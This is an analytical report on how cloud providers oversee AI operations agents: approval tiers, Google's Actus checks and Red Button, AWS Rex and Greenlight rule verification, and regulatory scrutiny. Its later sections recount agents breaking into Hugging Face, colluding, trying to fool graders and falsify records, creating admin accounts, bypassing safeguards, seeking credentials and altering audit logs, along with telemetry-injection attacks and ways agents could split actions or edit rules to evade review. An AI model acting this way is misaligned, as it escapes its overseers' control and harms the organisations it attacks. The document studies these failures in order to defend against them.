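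The first dispute is about AI's part in the outages. An internal document prepared for a meeting on 10 March listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. The Financial Times, which saw two versions of the document, reported that someone removed the reference before the meeting. Fortune (2026) reports that CNBC also saw documents with the original wording.

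Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon considers the cause unrelated to AI because its systems let one engineer's mistake affect more than it should have.

Both accounts could be accurate, because they partly cover different things. Amazon's reply concerns incidents within about a week, whereas the document described a pattern over several months. "AI-assisted changes" is also a broader category than "AI-written code". The deletion is weak evidence either way, since the author may have been correcting an error or removing something embarrassing.

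Last Week in AWS, a newsletter that often criticises Amazon, mocked the distinction between bad code from an AI and bad advice from one. The distinction affects what Amazon should fix, but it matters little for approval, because in both cases a person accepts an AI tool's output and puts it into effect.

According to Amazon, the AI tool in this incident only gave advice, and an engineer decided to follow it. This resembles L1 on Google's scale, where a person both approves and carries out the change. The engineer presumably had the power to refuse, but apparently relied on information from the tool, which relied on an old page. A second reviewer would have helped only if they had checked the advice against the system itself or known that the page was out of date.

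What Amazon did next is also disputed. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, drawing on the Financial Times, reported that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for all AI-assisted changes. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the technology behind Amazon's online store, reportedly set out the rule in an email, but Amazon says no such requirement exists (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* later presented the additional senior reviews as fact.

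According to NDTV, which cites internal documents obtained by Business Insider, Amazon also began a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 of its most important retail systems. Engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before deploying it. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes the reset as a temporary measure to slow changes to systems such as ordering and payments while Amazon strengthened its longer-term safeguards.

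Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. A rule that every change to certain systems needs two reviews, whether or not anyone used AI, would not conflict with that denial, which may explain some of the contradiction. Managers may also have proposed the senior sign-off and then dropped it. The public evidence supports the temporary two-review rule better than it supports a permanent rule about senior engineers.

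Requiring a senior engineer's approval is meant to ensure competence, but it sends the growing output of many junior engineers to a few people. It also depends on engineers admitting that they used AI. The two-review rule spreads the work more widely and depends on which system a change affects, which is easier to verify. However, it does not guarantee that either reviewer knows more than the author. Neither did the peer review that AWS required for production access after the Kiro incident, since, as The Stack pointed out, AWS did not specify who counts as a peer.

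### Reserving approval for the largest changes

The usual answer to fatigue is to require human approval only for the few actions that could affect a large part of the service. Google requires approval for critical operations, and Amazon's reset applied to 335 systems rather than all of them. Wharton recommends senior review of AI-assisted changes where revenue, legal compliance or customers are at stake.

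This approach keeps the review workload manageable if only 1% of the 3,000 daily actions need approval. Engineers would then have 30 requests to review, which would take five hours in total at ten minutes each. Two engineers could share them, and each would stay well below 50 requests a day. Anthropic's study of agents suggests that such a small share is plausible, because its model classified only 0.8% of the actions in a large sample as irreversible. But those agents did many kinds of work for Anthropic's customers, and the share could be higher in cloud operations.

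Deciding in advance which actions belong in the 1% is difficult, whether a person or software does it. Google's outage of June 2025 began with a policy record that contained blank fields. Writing such a record was routine, so a sorting rule based on the type of action would probably have let it through without review. Small actions can also add up to a large change that an engineer who approves only large changes would never see. Restarting one server is minor, but restarting a thousand in sequence may not be. An agent with unintended aims could split a large change into small ones to avoid review. A provider would need software that counts actions together and sends them to a human for approval when the total becomes too large.

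Role assignments should require human approval even when they affect only one account, and so should changes to the approval rules. Otherwise, an agent that could edit its own response plan could switch it to Autonomous and remove the approval requirement. These actions are rare enough that reviewing each one carefully would take little time.

Engineers who must approve critical operations may find it harder to stay competent if AI Operator deals with the minor incidents, because they will have fewer chances to learn how the systems fail. Papapanagiotou and colleagues consider it counterproductive to preserve manual intervention skills artificially once AI handles routine mitigation, and want engineers to design the limits within which agents work. A provider could still give these engineers practice through simulated outages, some of which should include an agent recommending the wrong action.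 It could also measure what share of the wrong recommendations they reject, a figure no hyperscaler has yet published.

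## Automated checks, emergency stops and outside scrutiny

When an agent acts without human approval, only software can block a bad request in time. Shawn Bice, a vice president at Amazon, wants people to stop approving every step and instead oversee an agent whose main limits were verified in advance, according to Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*. Such limits can cover far more actions than a team could review, but they protect only against problems that the people who wrote them anticipated.

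### A traffic-drain request at Google

Google's agents send their production changes through Actus, so AI Operator cannot run a script directly against the infrastructure. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe the checks that Actus makes but do not show a complete request, so the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a service runs in five clusters, each at 65% capacity, and one starts returning errors. AI Operator proposes to drain that cluster, which means removing it from the load balancer so that its traffic goes to the other four.

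Actus first gives the agent a filtered catalogue of mitigation tools, such as draining traffic or adding capacity. If the agent chooses a drain, it submits the request for evaluation. Actus then fills in the details to produce a concrete plan, such as removing a specific cluster's entry for a specific service.

Actus then does a dry run, which here would predict that the other four clusters will run at about 81% of capacity. It also checks that the action relates to an open incident and doesn't conflict with another action already under way. If an engineer were already draining a second cluster, the load on the remaining three would be 108% of their capacity, even though either drain would be safe alone.

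Google also assesses the risk of each action under current conditions, including the time of day, other incidents, releases in progress and how much more unreliability the service can have before it misses its target. If the request came on a busy evening, with every cluster at 75%, the drain would leave the other four at 94%, which is enough to carry the traffic but leaves little spare capacity. When the risk score is high or production looks abnormal, Actus downgrades the request from L3, where the agent acts alone, to L2, which requires an engineer's approval. If every cluster were at 85%, the other four would need 106% of their capacity, and the capacity check should prevent the drain.

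If the request passes, Actus carries out the drain and keeps checking the infrastructure until it determines whether the operation succeeded. AI Operator separately monitors whether the alert clears, because the drain may succeed without resolving the incident, for instance if the fault is in a database that all five clusters use.

These checks would block many harmful requests. An agent could not drain all five clusters, or drain one when there was no incident. But during a real incident, it might drain a healthy cluster instead of the faulty one. The request could pass because the incident would be open, there would be enough capacity and no other action would be in progress. The faulty cluster would then receive more traffic, and more users would see errors until somebody noticed, though this would do much less harm than losing the whole service.

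The incident check also depends on who can open an incident, because an agent that can open one could create the justification for its own request. Google's agents have tools that can update an incident's status, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not specify whether an agent can open one.

### How deterministic Actus is

Papapanagiotou and colleagues call Actus a control plane, a safety gateway and an agent, and write that it keeps AI models within "deterministic, human-controlled safety boundaries". A deterministic check always gives the same answer to the same request in the same circumstances, whereas a language model may give different answers.

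Most of the checks could be ordinary software. Looking up an incident needs no judgement, and Google describes the capacity check and the global rate limits as deterministic. Google has not explained how Actus turns the model's intention into a plan or calculates the risk score. If Actus uses a language model for either step, text that an attacker planted in a log might distort the check as well as mislead the agent.

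Google had a conventional version of this idea long before AI Operator. Schulman and Perot (2018) presented SRSly, a service that other automation queried before acting. A program submitted its planned action and what the action would affect, and SRSly approved or rejected it with a reason. One constraint barred automation from affecting Google Web Search if the engineer on call for it had recently received an alert. Schulman and Perot warned that SRSly's own configuration could be wrong.

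That warning applies to any deterministic check. Google's Service Control, the program behind the June 2025 outage, crashed in every region because it did what its code specified.

Determinism helps against an agent that keeps trying, because a fixed rule refuses the same request on the hundredth attempt as on the first. Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code, which relies on a model's judgement, blocked 89% of dangerous commands in the company's experiment. If its misses were independent, an agent that tried ten dangerous commands would get at least one through about 69% of the time (1 − 0.89¹⁰). But an agent that finds a gap in a fixed rule can use it every time until somebody closes it.

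### Circuit breakers and the Red Button

Google also requires rate limits for each agent and automated circuit breakers, which cut an agent off if it gets stuck in a loop or uses too many resources. For example, an agent that misreads a graph and restarts the same program every minute should lose the ability to restart it after a few attempts.

Schulman and Perot described a related mechanism that responds to results. SRSly could stop approving upgrades to the network switches in server racks if recent upgrades had broken any of them. This can catch a fault that nobody foresaw, although only after it has done damage. It would not protect against an action that needs to succeed only once, such as giving another account a powerful role.

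For emergencies, Actus has what Google calls the "Red Button". Engineers can use it to pause all agent actions in progress, block new ones, or revoke L3 permissions across the fleet. After a revocation, agents can still investigate and propose changes, but each change needs human approval.

Pausing an agent does not reverse what it has already done. A half-finished drain might leave a cluster with part of its traffic, and any account the agent had created would still exist. Google stores a record of every AI Operator run, which should help engineers find what they need to undo.

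The Red Button also may not stop every change an agent has started. In the simulated outage, for instance, Gemini's repair reached production through ordinary automation. Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not say whether the button would stop such a deployment. If it doesn't, engineers would have to stop it separately.

An emergency stop must work when much else has failed. During Facebook's 2021 outage, engineers could not use their repair tools because those tools relied on the network that was down. Google has not disclosed whether its Red Button depends on the same network and login systems as the services it protects.

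Pressing it could also cause problems. Google intends it for "catastrophic, complex outages", when engineers are already busy, and they would also have to handle everything the agents had been doing. AWS could disable its DNS automation worldwide in October 2025 because people could manage without it for a while. A provider could test whether the same is true of its agents by regularly switching them off for a day.

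### AWS Rex

Actus checks a whole mitigation at once, while AWS's Trusted Remote Execution (Rex) checks much smaller steps. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* explains that a script usually has all the permissions of the account that runs it, so a script written to read a log file could also delete the file. The risk grows when an agent writes a script during an incident and runs it immediately, because nobody has reviewed it.

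Rex scripts are written in a small programming language that can access the computer only through operations that Rex provides, such as reading a file, stopping a program or contacting another machine. Before each operation, Rex checks a policy that the service owner has written in Cedar, AWS's language for access rules.

In AWS's demonstration, a two-line script tries to write a file and then read it. The policy allows only opening and reading, so Rex blocks the script from creating the file. Once the owner changes the policy to also allow creating and writing, the same script works.

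Rex is also designed to prevent changes between the check and the operation. According to Help Net Security's *AWS open sources Trusted Remote Execution to control what AI agents touch*, it refers to files by a handle to the open file where possible instead of by name, which makes it harder to substitute a different file after the check. A similar check that had become outdated started AWS's October 2025 outage.

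Trusted Remote Execution's *Remote Execution via SSM* describes an arrangement in which the service's owner prepares several documents, each with its own policy, and AWS's permissions system determines which ones an agent can use. The agent supplies only the script, not the policy. An agent with access only to the document for reading logs cannot pick the one that allows restarts.

Rex cannot check whether a permitted restart is a good idea. When it refuses an operation, it sends the agent an error so the agent can adjust. This helps an agent that made a mistake, but a misaligned model could use the errors to work out which operations Rex allows. Operators would therefore want an alert when an agent is refused many times.

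Two engineers who work on AWS's database services introduced Rex as a response to the problems of running production systems. They do not say whether AWS uses it on its own systems.

### AWS Greenlight

Writing a policy for every agent takes work. At its conference in early December 2026, AWS introduced a preview of Greenlight, which uses a language model to do much of that work. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, customers choose materials such as security standards, procedures and logs of an agent's past actions, and the model drafts rules from them.

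Greenlight then uses automated reasoning, which applies mathematical logic to rules and systems, to find conflicting rules and ways the agent could reach something outside its approved access. Before approving a rule, people can see which past actions it would have blocked. Approved rules go to a gateway or a sandbox (a restricted environment where the agent runs), and the agent can use only the tools and network destinations the customer has allowed.

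The rules run outside the agent's software. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains why the gateway works this way. A model may ignore an instruction in its prompt, by mistake or because an attacker has planted a conflicting one, so AWS recommends treating the model as untrusted and checking each request after it leaves the agent. The gateway also hides tools that the rules would never let the agent use. This gives the agent fewer chances to make mistakes, but operators lose a possible warning sign, since an agent will rarely try to use a tool it cannot see.

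Greenlight is a product for customers. EconoTimes' *AWS Uses Automated Reasoning to Verify AI-Agent Access Controls* (2026) reports that AWS also uses it to assess whether AI agents can be trusted with critical security tasks. The article is a brief report of remarks by Amazon's chief security officer and does not establish that Greenlight controls the agents that change AWS's infrastructure.

### What a proof about rules covers

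ITWeb reported that Garman, who heads AWS, told the conference that mathematical logic rules out "any way an agent can break a specified rule". His claim covers only rules that someone has specified.

Suppose a company wants to be certain that no agent can delete a production database, and its rules let agents delete any database not labeled "production". The software searches for a request that the rules allow but the company wants to prevent, and if it finds one, returns it as a counterexample. If it proves that no such request exists, the rules meet the requirement for every possible request, including those no tester would think to try.

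AWS's *Prove it part 2* notes that a sound system may be unable to determine the result, and should report that rather than guess. The company then has to decide whether to block the action or let it through.

In the database example, the proof depends on how the company has described its systems. The software will find a production database with a missing label only if the description allows for that case. If the description assumes that every production database is labelled correctly, the proof will succeed even though an agent could still delete one that somebody forgot to label. Bice acknowledged to Computertrends that a proof applies only to the policies and the system that an organisation has specified and modelled.

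An agent can also supply wrong facts when it makes a request. In one of AWS's examples, an online shop's agent may give a bulk discount only to platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's status comes from a signed token that the model cannot alter, but the model supplies the number of items. The rule checks that this number is at least 50, but not that the customer really ordered that many. Similarly, a rule that limits an operations agent's drains according to a cluster's load is much stronger if the load comes from the monitoring system than if it comes from the agent.

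Missing rules matter less where the system denies everything by default, because an agent cannot use a tool that nobody has allowed. Gaps in the rules for allowed tools are still dangerous. If a team allows restarts but forgets to limit how many, the proof will not reveal the omission unless someone has stated a requirement about it. Teams also have to agree on the requirements. Bice said that legal, financial and other teams may want conflicting rules, and that Greenlight can find the conflict but people have to resolve it.

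Even complete rules for single actions can allow a harmful sequence. AWS left stored state out of Cedar to keep its policies easy to analyse, so Cedar alone cannot count an agent's earlier restarts and could approve a thousand of them one by one. In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, a language whose rules can depend on an agent's earlier actions, as InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains. For instance, a Dogwood rule could refuse a restart if the agent had restarted ten other servers in the past hour. Greenlight's rules use Dogwood, according to DonanımHaber's *Kontrolden çıkan yapay zeka ajanları matematikle durdurulacak*.

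This helps with sequences that somebody anticipated and that appear in the record. If the system counted each agent separately, two agents could still split the restarts and each stay under the limit. AWS plans to add support for multi-agent systems to Greenlight but did not include it in the preview.

### Garman's error rate

Garman justified Greenlight by calculating that an agent that makes an error in 0.1% of its steps would succeed at a 1,000-step task about 35% of the time. The chance of no error is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, which is closer to 37%. The assumptions behind the calculation matter more than this small difference.

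It treats every error as fatal to the task, but an agent can often notice a failed step and try another. It also assumes that errors are independent, so a mistake at one step doesn't make a mistake at the next more likely. Suppose an agent misunderstands one task in every 1,000 and gets every step of that task wrong, but makes no mistakes in the other 999. Its average error rate per step is still 0.1%, yet it completes 99.9% of its tasks without an error.

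Greenlight would not prevent every error counted in the calculation either. It blocks actions that break a rule, but an agent can restart the wrong server without breaking one. If half the errors broke a rule and blocking them did no harm, the chance of an error-free task would rise from 37% to about 61% (0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰).

The calculation does not apply to deliberate misbehaviour. A misaligned model might make no errors for 999 steps and then do something harmful on the thousandth because that was the best opportunity.

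The same problem applies to calculations for layered checks. If three checks each miss 10% of accidental errors, and their misses are independent, only one error in 1,000 gets past all three. But a model with information about how the checks work could search for an action that all three allow. Stephen Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, told Observer that companies should have a second model judge an agent's output on important work, and that many designs lack this. A second model would probably catch many blunders. It would protect less against planted text that misleads both models, or against an aim that both acquired from similar training.

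By contrast, if a fixed rule forbids deletion and the agent has no other way to delete anything, the rule prevents both accidental and deliberate deletions, regardless of the agent's error rate.

### Who can change the checks

An agent that can edit a rule can get around it without breaking it, so protecting Actus means protecting its code, limits and tool catalogue, along with the capacity data and incident records it reads. Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not say who may change these, or whether a change needs more than one person's approval.

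They also do not exempt safety systems from the coding and review that AI increasingly does at Google. Agents can influence AI Operator through the playbooks they write and the repair plans that the grading model files after a failure. If one agent implemented such a plan and another reviewed the code, models would be doing most of the work of changing an agent that acts on production systems. Google has not said how much of this work people do.

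The best protection in this process is probably the set of expert-verified answers that Google uses to decide whether to promote agents. If agents could alter those answers, they would influence their own promotion.

At AWS, Greenlight can draft the rules from logs, so they can be based partly on the agent's own behaviour. If an agent has routinely read a database that it does not need, Greenlight might propose a rule that permits this. A misaligned agent could, in principle, establish a habit that looks harmless and get it written into the rules. People would have to approve the rule first, but they might see the long record of uneventful use as a reason to approve it.

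Developers can also start Greenlight from coding agents such as Kiro and Claude Code by typing "govern my agent". Help Net Security reports that agents cannot change or bypass the rules because enforcement takes place outside the agents. This is true of the running agent if its own account cannot edit the rules. But a coding assistant that works with its developer's permissions may be able to deploy new rules if the developer can. Customers can avoid this by reserving permission to deploy rules for accounts that no agent uses.

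Automated reasoning can help people review rule changes. In one of AWS's examples, a shop's agent cannot give discounts on limited-edition products. An administrator edits the rule to block these discounts only on orders of more than 200 items. The extra condition makes the rule look stricter, but an order for 73 limited-edition items now qualifies for the discount. AWS's software reports that the new version is more permissive. It calculates this result independently of the model that drafted the rule, so a reviewer can use it to check the model's explanation.

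### What outsiders can inspect

AWS has published the code of Rex, Cedar and Dogwood, so researchers can look for flaws in it, but the code does not show which rules AWS applies to agents on its own infrastructure. Google has described Actus but has not released it. Outsiders therefore mostly depend on the companies' own accounts.

Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Observer that customers need independent ways to test the controls when one company supplies the infrastructure, the software that runs the agents and the security around them. She was talking about customers' agents, but her point applies even more to the provider's internal agents, which customers cannot test at all. NCC Group's 2023 review of AWS's Nitro System is a precedent for letting an outside firm examine a provider's internal design.

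Financial regulators have stronger powers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, has applied since January 2025. It lets European supervisors designate technology companies as critical to the financial sector, demand information from them, inspect their premises and issue recommendations. In November 2025, the supervisors designated 19 companies, including the European businesses of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. A company can decline a recommendation if it explains why, but national authorities can ultimately require banks to stop using the service.

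DORA has no separate rules for AI agents, but it covers a provider's security, risk management, testing and incident handling regardless of the technology. An internal agent that can change services used by banks therefore appears to fall within the supervisors' powers, though they may not have examined such an agent.

The UK has a similar regime for companies that the Treasury designates as critical third parties to the financial sector. Its requirements, which include managing changes safely and reporting serious incidents, would apply whether a person or an agent made the change. Both regimes exist to protect finance, but other customers could also benefit from the scrutiny because they share much of the banks' cloud infrastructure.

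Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to name the people responsible for their AI agents and to keep records of what the agents do. A hyperscaler could follow this advice for its internal agents, but the advice does not give outsiders any right to see the records.

Those records would determine how much an inspector could learn. Missing logs hampered the Cyber Safety Review Board's inquiry into the stolen Microsoft key. An inspector of Actus would want to know how many changes agents made without approval, how often Actus downgraded a request, and who had changed its rules and when. In a test environment, the inspector could also submit requests that Actus should refuse and count how many get through.

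## Evidence on whether models stay within their authority

AI agents have repeatedly gone beyond their instructions in tests, and in a few cases they have attacked real organisations unconnected to the test. The reasons are usually harder to establish than the behaviour itself, but they matter to a provider because they determine when an agent is likely to do the same thing again and what would prevent it.

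### Four explanations for one action

Suppose an engineer asks an operations agent to restore a failing service, and the agent deletes another team's database. It may have made an error, such as mistaking the database for its own test copy. Or it may have known the database belonged to another team and deleted it anyway because the failing service needed the storage. The second case would be over-zealous pursuit of an assigned task, in which the agent breaks a limit to reach a goal the operator gave it.

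An attacker might also have manipulated the agent by planting a false log entry that blamed the database for the failure. Finally, the model might have deleted the database to serve a persistent aim of its own. For example, the database might have held records that would have led engineers to restrict the agent's access, and the model might try to remove such records whatever task it was given.

Investigators can look for different evidence of each:

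| Explanation | Evidence for it | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The agent's records show a false belief about the system or its permissions | Better information and narrower permissions |
| Over-zealous pursuit | The action helps with the task, and such actions become more common as tasks get harder | Clearer limits, and training that does not reward breaking them |
| Manipulation | Text from an attacker recommended the action, and the behaviour stops without it | Removing or masking untrusted text |
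| Persistent aim | The agent works towards the same outcome in unrelated tasks, even at a cost to them | Retraining or withdrawing the model |

Developers often also describe over-zealous behaviour as misaligned, and it can come from a habit that training has strengthened. But an agent that exceeds its limits only to finish its task has no use for more access once the task is done.

The advice from an outdated wiki that contributed to one of Amazon's retail outages was an error. The Kiro incident may have been an error or over-zealous pursuit of its task, but the public accounts don't include enough of the tool's reasoning to tell.

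### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and on the same day Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside analysis, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates the abilities and behaviour of AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

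The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit a specified weakness in a program. An agent proves success by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity in its products, to measure everything the models could do. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but they could install software from a shared store.

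Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, 93% were among those 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task began leaving messages in the shared store, where other agents found them. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them for the others, and about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They ran commands on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Within 13 hours of controlling a single server process, they could start their own programs in other clusters, which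 is control-plane authority over part of another company's infrastructure.

### Why the agents attacked

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly sought to understand the scorer, the program that graded them. Within hours of the first message, the agents had found a way to produce the flag for any task. But their instructions allowed them to exploit only the specified weakness, and they expected the scorer to check their records and fail any agent that had obtained the flag another way. They looked for ways to make a false success appear legitimate, and went to Hugging Face for clues. OpenAI had not implemented the check on their records, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

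OpenAI's report gives more weight to a simpler motive: the agents were looking for solutions. Both motives may have been present, but many agents had already concluded that their tasks were impossible, so they would have had little reason to look for legitimate solutions.

Agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical but took part anyway, so error does not explain the attack well. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* describes one case in which an agent judged the activity malicious and declined to participate.

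No outside attacker directed the agents, but they influenced one another. One agent sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the message board during its active periods. Others recruited volunteers for experiments that might ruin the volunteers' own tasks, choosing agents with little budget left. OpenAI lists messages from other models, impossible tasks and the models' persistence among the causes of the agents' behavior.

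Over-zealous pursuit of the assigned task fits best, but not perfectly, because an agent that sacrifices its own result to help hundreds of others cheat is doing more than trying too hard at its task. Wijk and colleagues attribute participation partly to a general inclination to help other agents. This inclination and the tendency to cheat graders seem to have carried over from training. OpenAI found that cheating increased during the training runs that contributed to the main model involved, and that some of it earned rewards. Serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, also rose sharply in one run.

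These habits resemble a persistent aim in that they appeared in more than one task and nobody intended them, but they are much narrower than an aim to control infrastructure. Where agents explained why they were falsifying their records, they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not human investigators. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was exploring what it could do.

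The investigation could not establish how far the agents would have gone. Activity fell on 12 July, after many of their runs had ended for reasons the investigators did not learn, so it is unclear when the agents would have stopped by themselves. The scope the investigators had agreed with OpenAI excluded whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Wijk and colleagues also could not run new tests on the main model, a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release. Cotra, giving her personal view in the post *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack "a major warning shot". That seems a fair description of what the agents were able and willing to do, but it does not establish what they were trying to achieve.

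### Access that outlasted a test

OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice the problem. On 27 June, its on-call staff traced an alert to agents communicating through the shared store, but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity made the store unavailable, staff found that agents had gained administrator access. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the known routes. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these and other signs as missed or ignored. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face cut off their access.

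Agents had also attacked OpenAI's own research infrastructure. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found secrets that earlier agents had left and used them to regain administrator access to the store. The attackers also gained full control of a cluster that OpenAI ran in a public cloud. In response, OpenAI began rebuilding the cluster and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

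The agents could have done all of this without aiming to keep control, since more access could help an agent with its test. But later agents could use the secrets whatever the first ones had used them for. OpenAI was still able to withdraw the access, although it had to shut down the models and rebuild systems to do so.

It is uncertain how often the same models would behave this way in ordinary use. OpenAI reports that its production instructions and agent software can reduce attacks on infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. It also found that an automated reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI designed the tests after the incident, when it knew what to look for.

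Most operations agents are not given hacking tasks, but they do face problems they cannot solve with their permissions, such as a fault in another team's service. OpenAI found that participation in the message board and the attack could rise with task difficulty and the amount of reasoning an agent was allowed. An operations agent may therefore be riskiest during a long outage, when every permitted repair has failed.

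### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra engaged in unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than previous OpenAI models did. Supply-chain attacks tamper with software that other people rely on.

The attacks took place only in simulations, so the finding does not show how often Astra would attack anyone in ordinary use. The increase could mean that Astra is more willing to attack than its predecessors, better at it, or both. The finding also does not show whether the attacks came from over-zealousness or a persistent aim.

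OpenAI's own simulation gave a more favourable comparison. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the simulation produced 34 flags of severity three or higher for Astra in 54,218 tasks, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face attack. Astra's rate was about one flag per 1,600 tasks. However, Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol did.

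Several of the flagged cases resemble mistakes or abuses that could happen in cloud operations. In one, Astra changed a deployment script to get around a production safeguard. In another, it bypassed an application's access controls and created users directly in the database. In a third, it enabled every available action, turned off approval for individual actions, and then scheduled an automated job. If a provider's agents did 3,000 tasks a day and Astra's rate carried over, there would be about two such cases daily. OpenAI's tasks may be riskier or safer than a provider's, so this estimate shows only that a low rate can produce frequent incidents in a large fleet.

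The two tests' results are compatible, since a model can break limits less often across a wide range of tasks but more often when it has a good opportunity for a particular kind of attack. A provider would need both kinds of test, because an average over routine work can hide what an agent does in a rare situation.

An earlier incident at the Institute also involved Anthropic's models. In July 2026, agents in its cyber tests acted against real targets on the internet. Simon Willison, a software developer, notes that the Institute had deliberately given them internet access and disabled the classifiers, and he found the result "entirely unsurprising". Most of the reported cases involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and a few involved GPT-5.6 Sol. According to SecurityBrief UK, the Institute attributed the behaviour to persistent pursuit of the assigned objective, the second of the four explanations.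 The agents had not broken containment, so the incident is evidence only about how they used the access they had.

### An agent blocked at AWS

At Amazon's developer conference in December 2026, Neha Rungta, the director of applied science at AWS, described an experiment in which an agent was trying to complete a build (the process of turning source code into a usable program) but its restrictions kept it from obtaining a software package it needed. MarketBeat (2026) reports that the agent tried to get around the restrictions, including by looking for cloud credentials and trying to alter an audit log, but the restrictions blocked those actions.

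Looking for credentials fits over-zealous pursuit of the task, because they might have helped the agent obtain the package. Its attempt to change the audit log is harder to explain. The change could also have helped with the build if a check used the log to decide what to allow, but the attempt looks more like concealment if the log only recorded what the agent had done. MarketBeat's brief, machine-written summary of Rungta's example doesn't include the agent's reasoning or the log's purpose, so it isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

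The experiment supports Rungta's advice to contain agents and verify their proposed actions, but AWS sells products for doing this. A single blocked attempt does not show how often the barriers would stop an agent, particularly one that had learned from previous refusals.

### Feeding false telemetry to operations agents

Operations agents can also go wrong when the model has no unusual aim and reasons soundly from what it has read. They depend on telemetry (the logs and measurements a system produces about itself), some of which contains text from outsiders. For example, a failed login may leave the attempted username in a log.

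Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (2026), tested whether an attacker could exploit this. The attacker could reach the target only through its public interface and did not know which agent or model the target used. The attacker caused errors that left text in the telemetry giving a false cause for the problem and a harmful way to fix it.

The experiment used three demonstration applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service. The team combined them with two kinds of agent, two language models and three harmful repairs, such as installing an old version of a program with known security holes. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for a total of 180 trials. An attack counted as successful if the agent proposed or carried out the attacker's repair.

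The attacks succeeded 90% of the time on average. (The failures that the paper lists add up to 20, which would make it 89%.) Rates ranged from 82% for the hotel service, where the telemetry distorted most of the planted text, to 97% for the social network. The attacks succeeded less often against the newer model, GPT-4.1 (84%), than against GPT-4o (96%). At the 82% rate, an attacker who made two independent attempts would succeed at least once about 97% of the time.

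By contrast, ordinary prompt injection, which tells the model to drop its task and follow new instructions, never succeeded in the same team's comparison. The agent identified the text as malicious in just over half of those trials. The false telemetry was more effective because the agent was still trying to repair the application, but with corrupted evidence that pointed to an apparently easy repair supplied by the attacker.

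Agents sometimes made the false explanation more convincing by adding accurate details, such as the software version in use. An engineer who checked those details would find them correct and might approve the repair. Approval therefore protects against this attack only if the engineer also checks the claimed cause, preferably against a source the attacker could not write to.

The results do not measure a success rate for current products. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the applications had no real fault, so there were few other explanations to compete with the planted one. The agents could also run commands directly, without a system like Google's Actus in between. An automated check might block the installation of unapproved software, but it would be less likely to stop a normally permitted action, such as a restart, that an agent took because of a false explanation.

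Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence that masks outsiders' text before the agent reads it. During set-up, software sends a distinctive marker through the application's public inputs and finds where it appears in the telemetry. After that, the defence replaces the text in those places with labels such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so an agent can still see that one user caused a hundred errors, but cannot read instructions hidden in the user's name.

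None of the attacks succeeded with the defence in place, and the team found no meaningful loss in the agents' ability to diagnose faults. The defence can miss text if the set-up overlooks an input or if a log has no regular structure. It also does not cover other sources that agents read, such as compromised tools. Masking customers' text would not have removed the messages that spread the Hugging Face attack, because they came from other agents, and it would not stop a model that had its own reason to cause harm.

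### Why copies of one model may fail together

Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the hundreds of agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of the same research model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Of 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined it.

Copies of a model have the same weights, so they share the habits and blind spots that training produced. They can still act differently because their tasks and inputs differ and their outputs are partly random. But an unusual situation that leads one copy to break a limit will probably have a similar effect on others. Communication makes this more likely, since one agent can share what it discovers with all the others.

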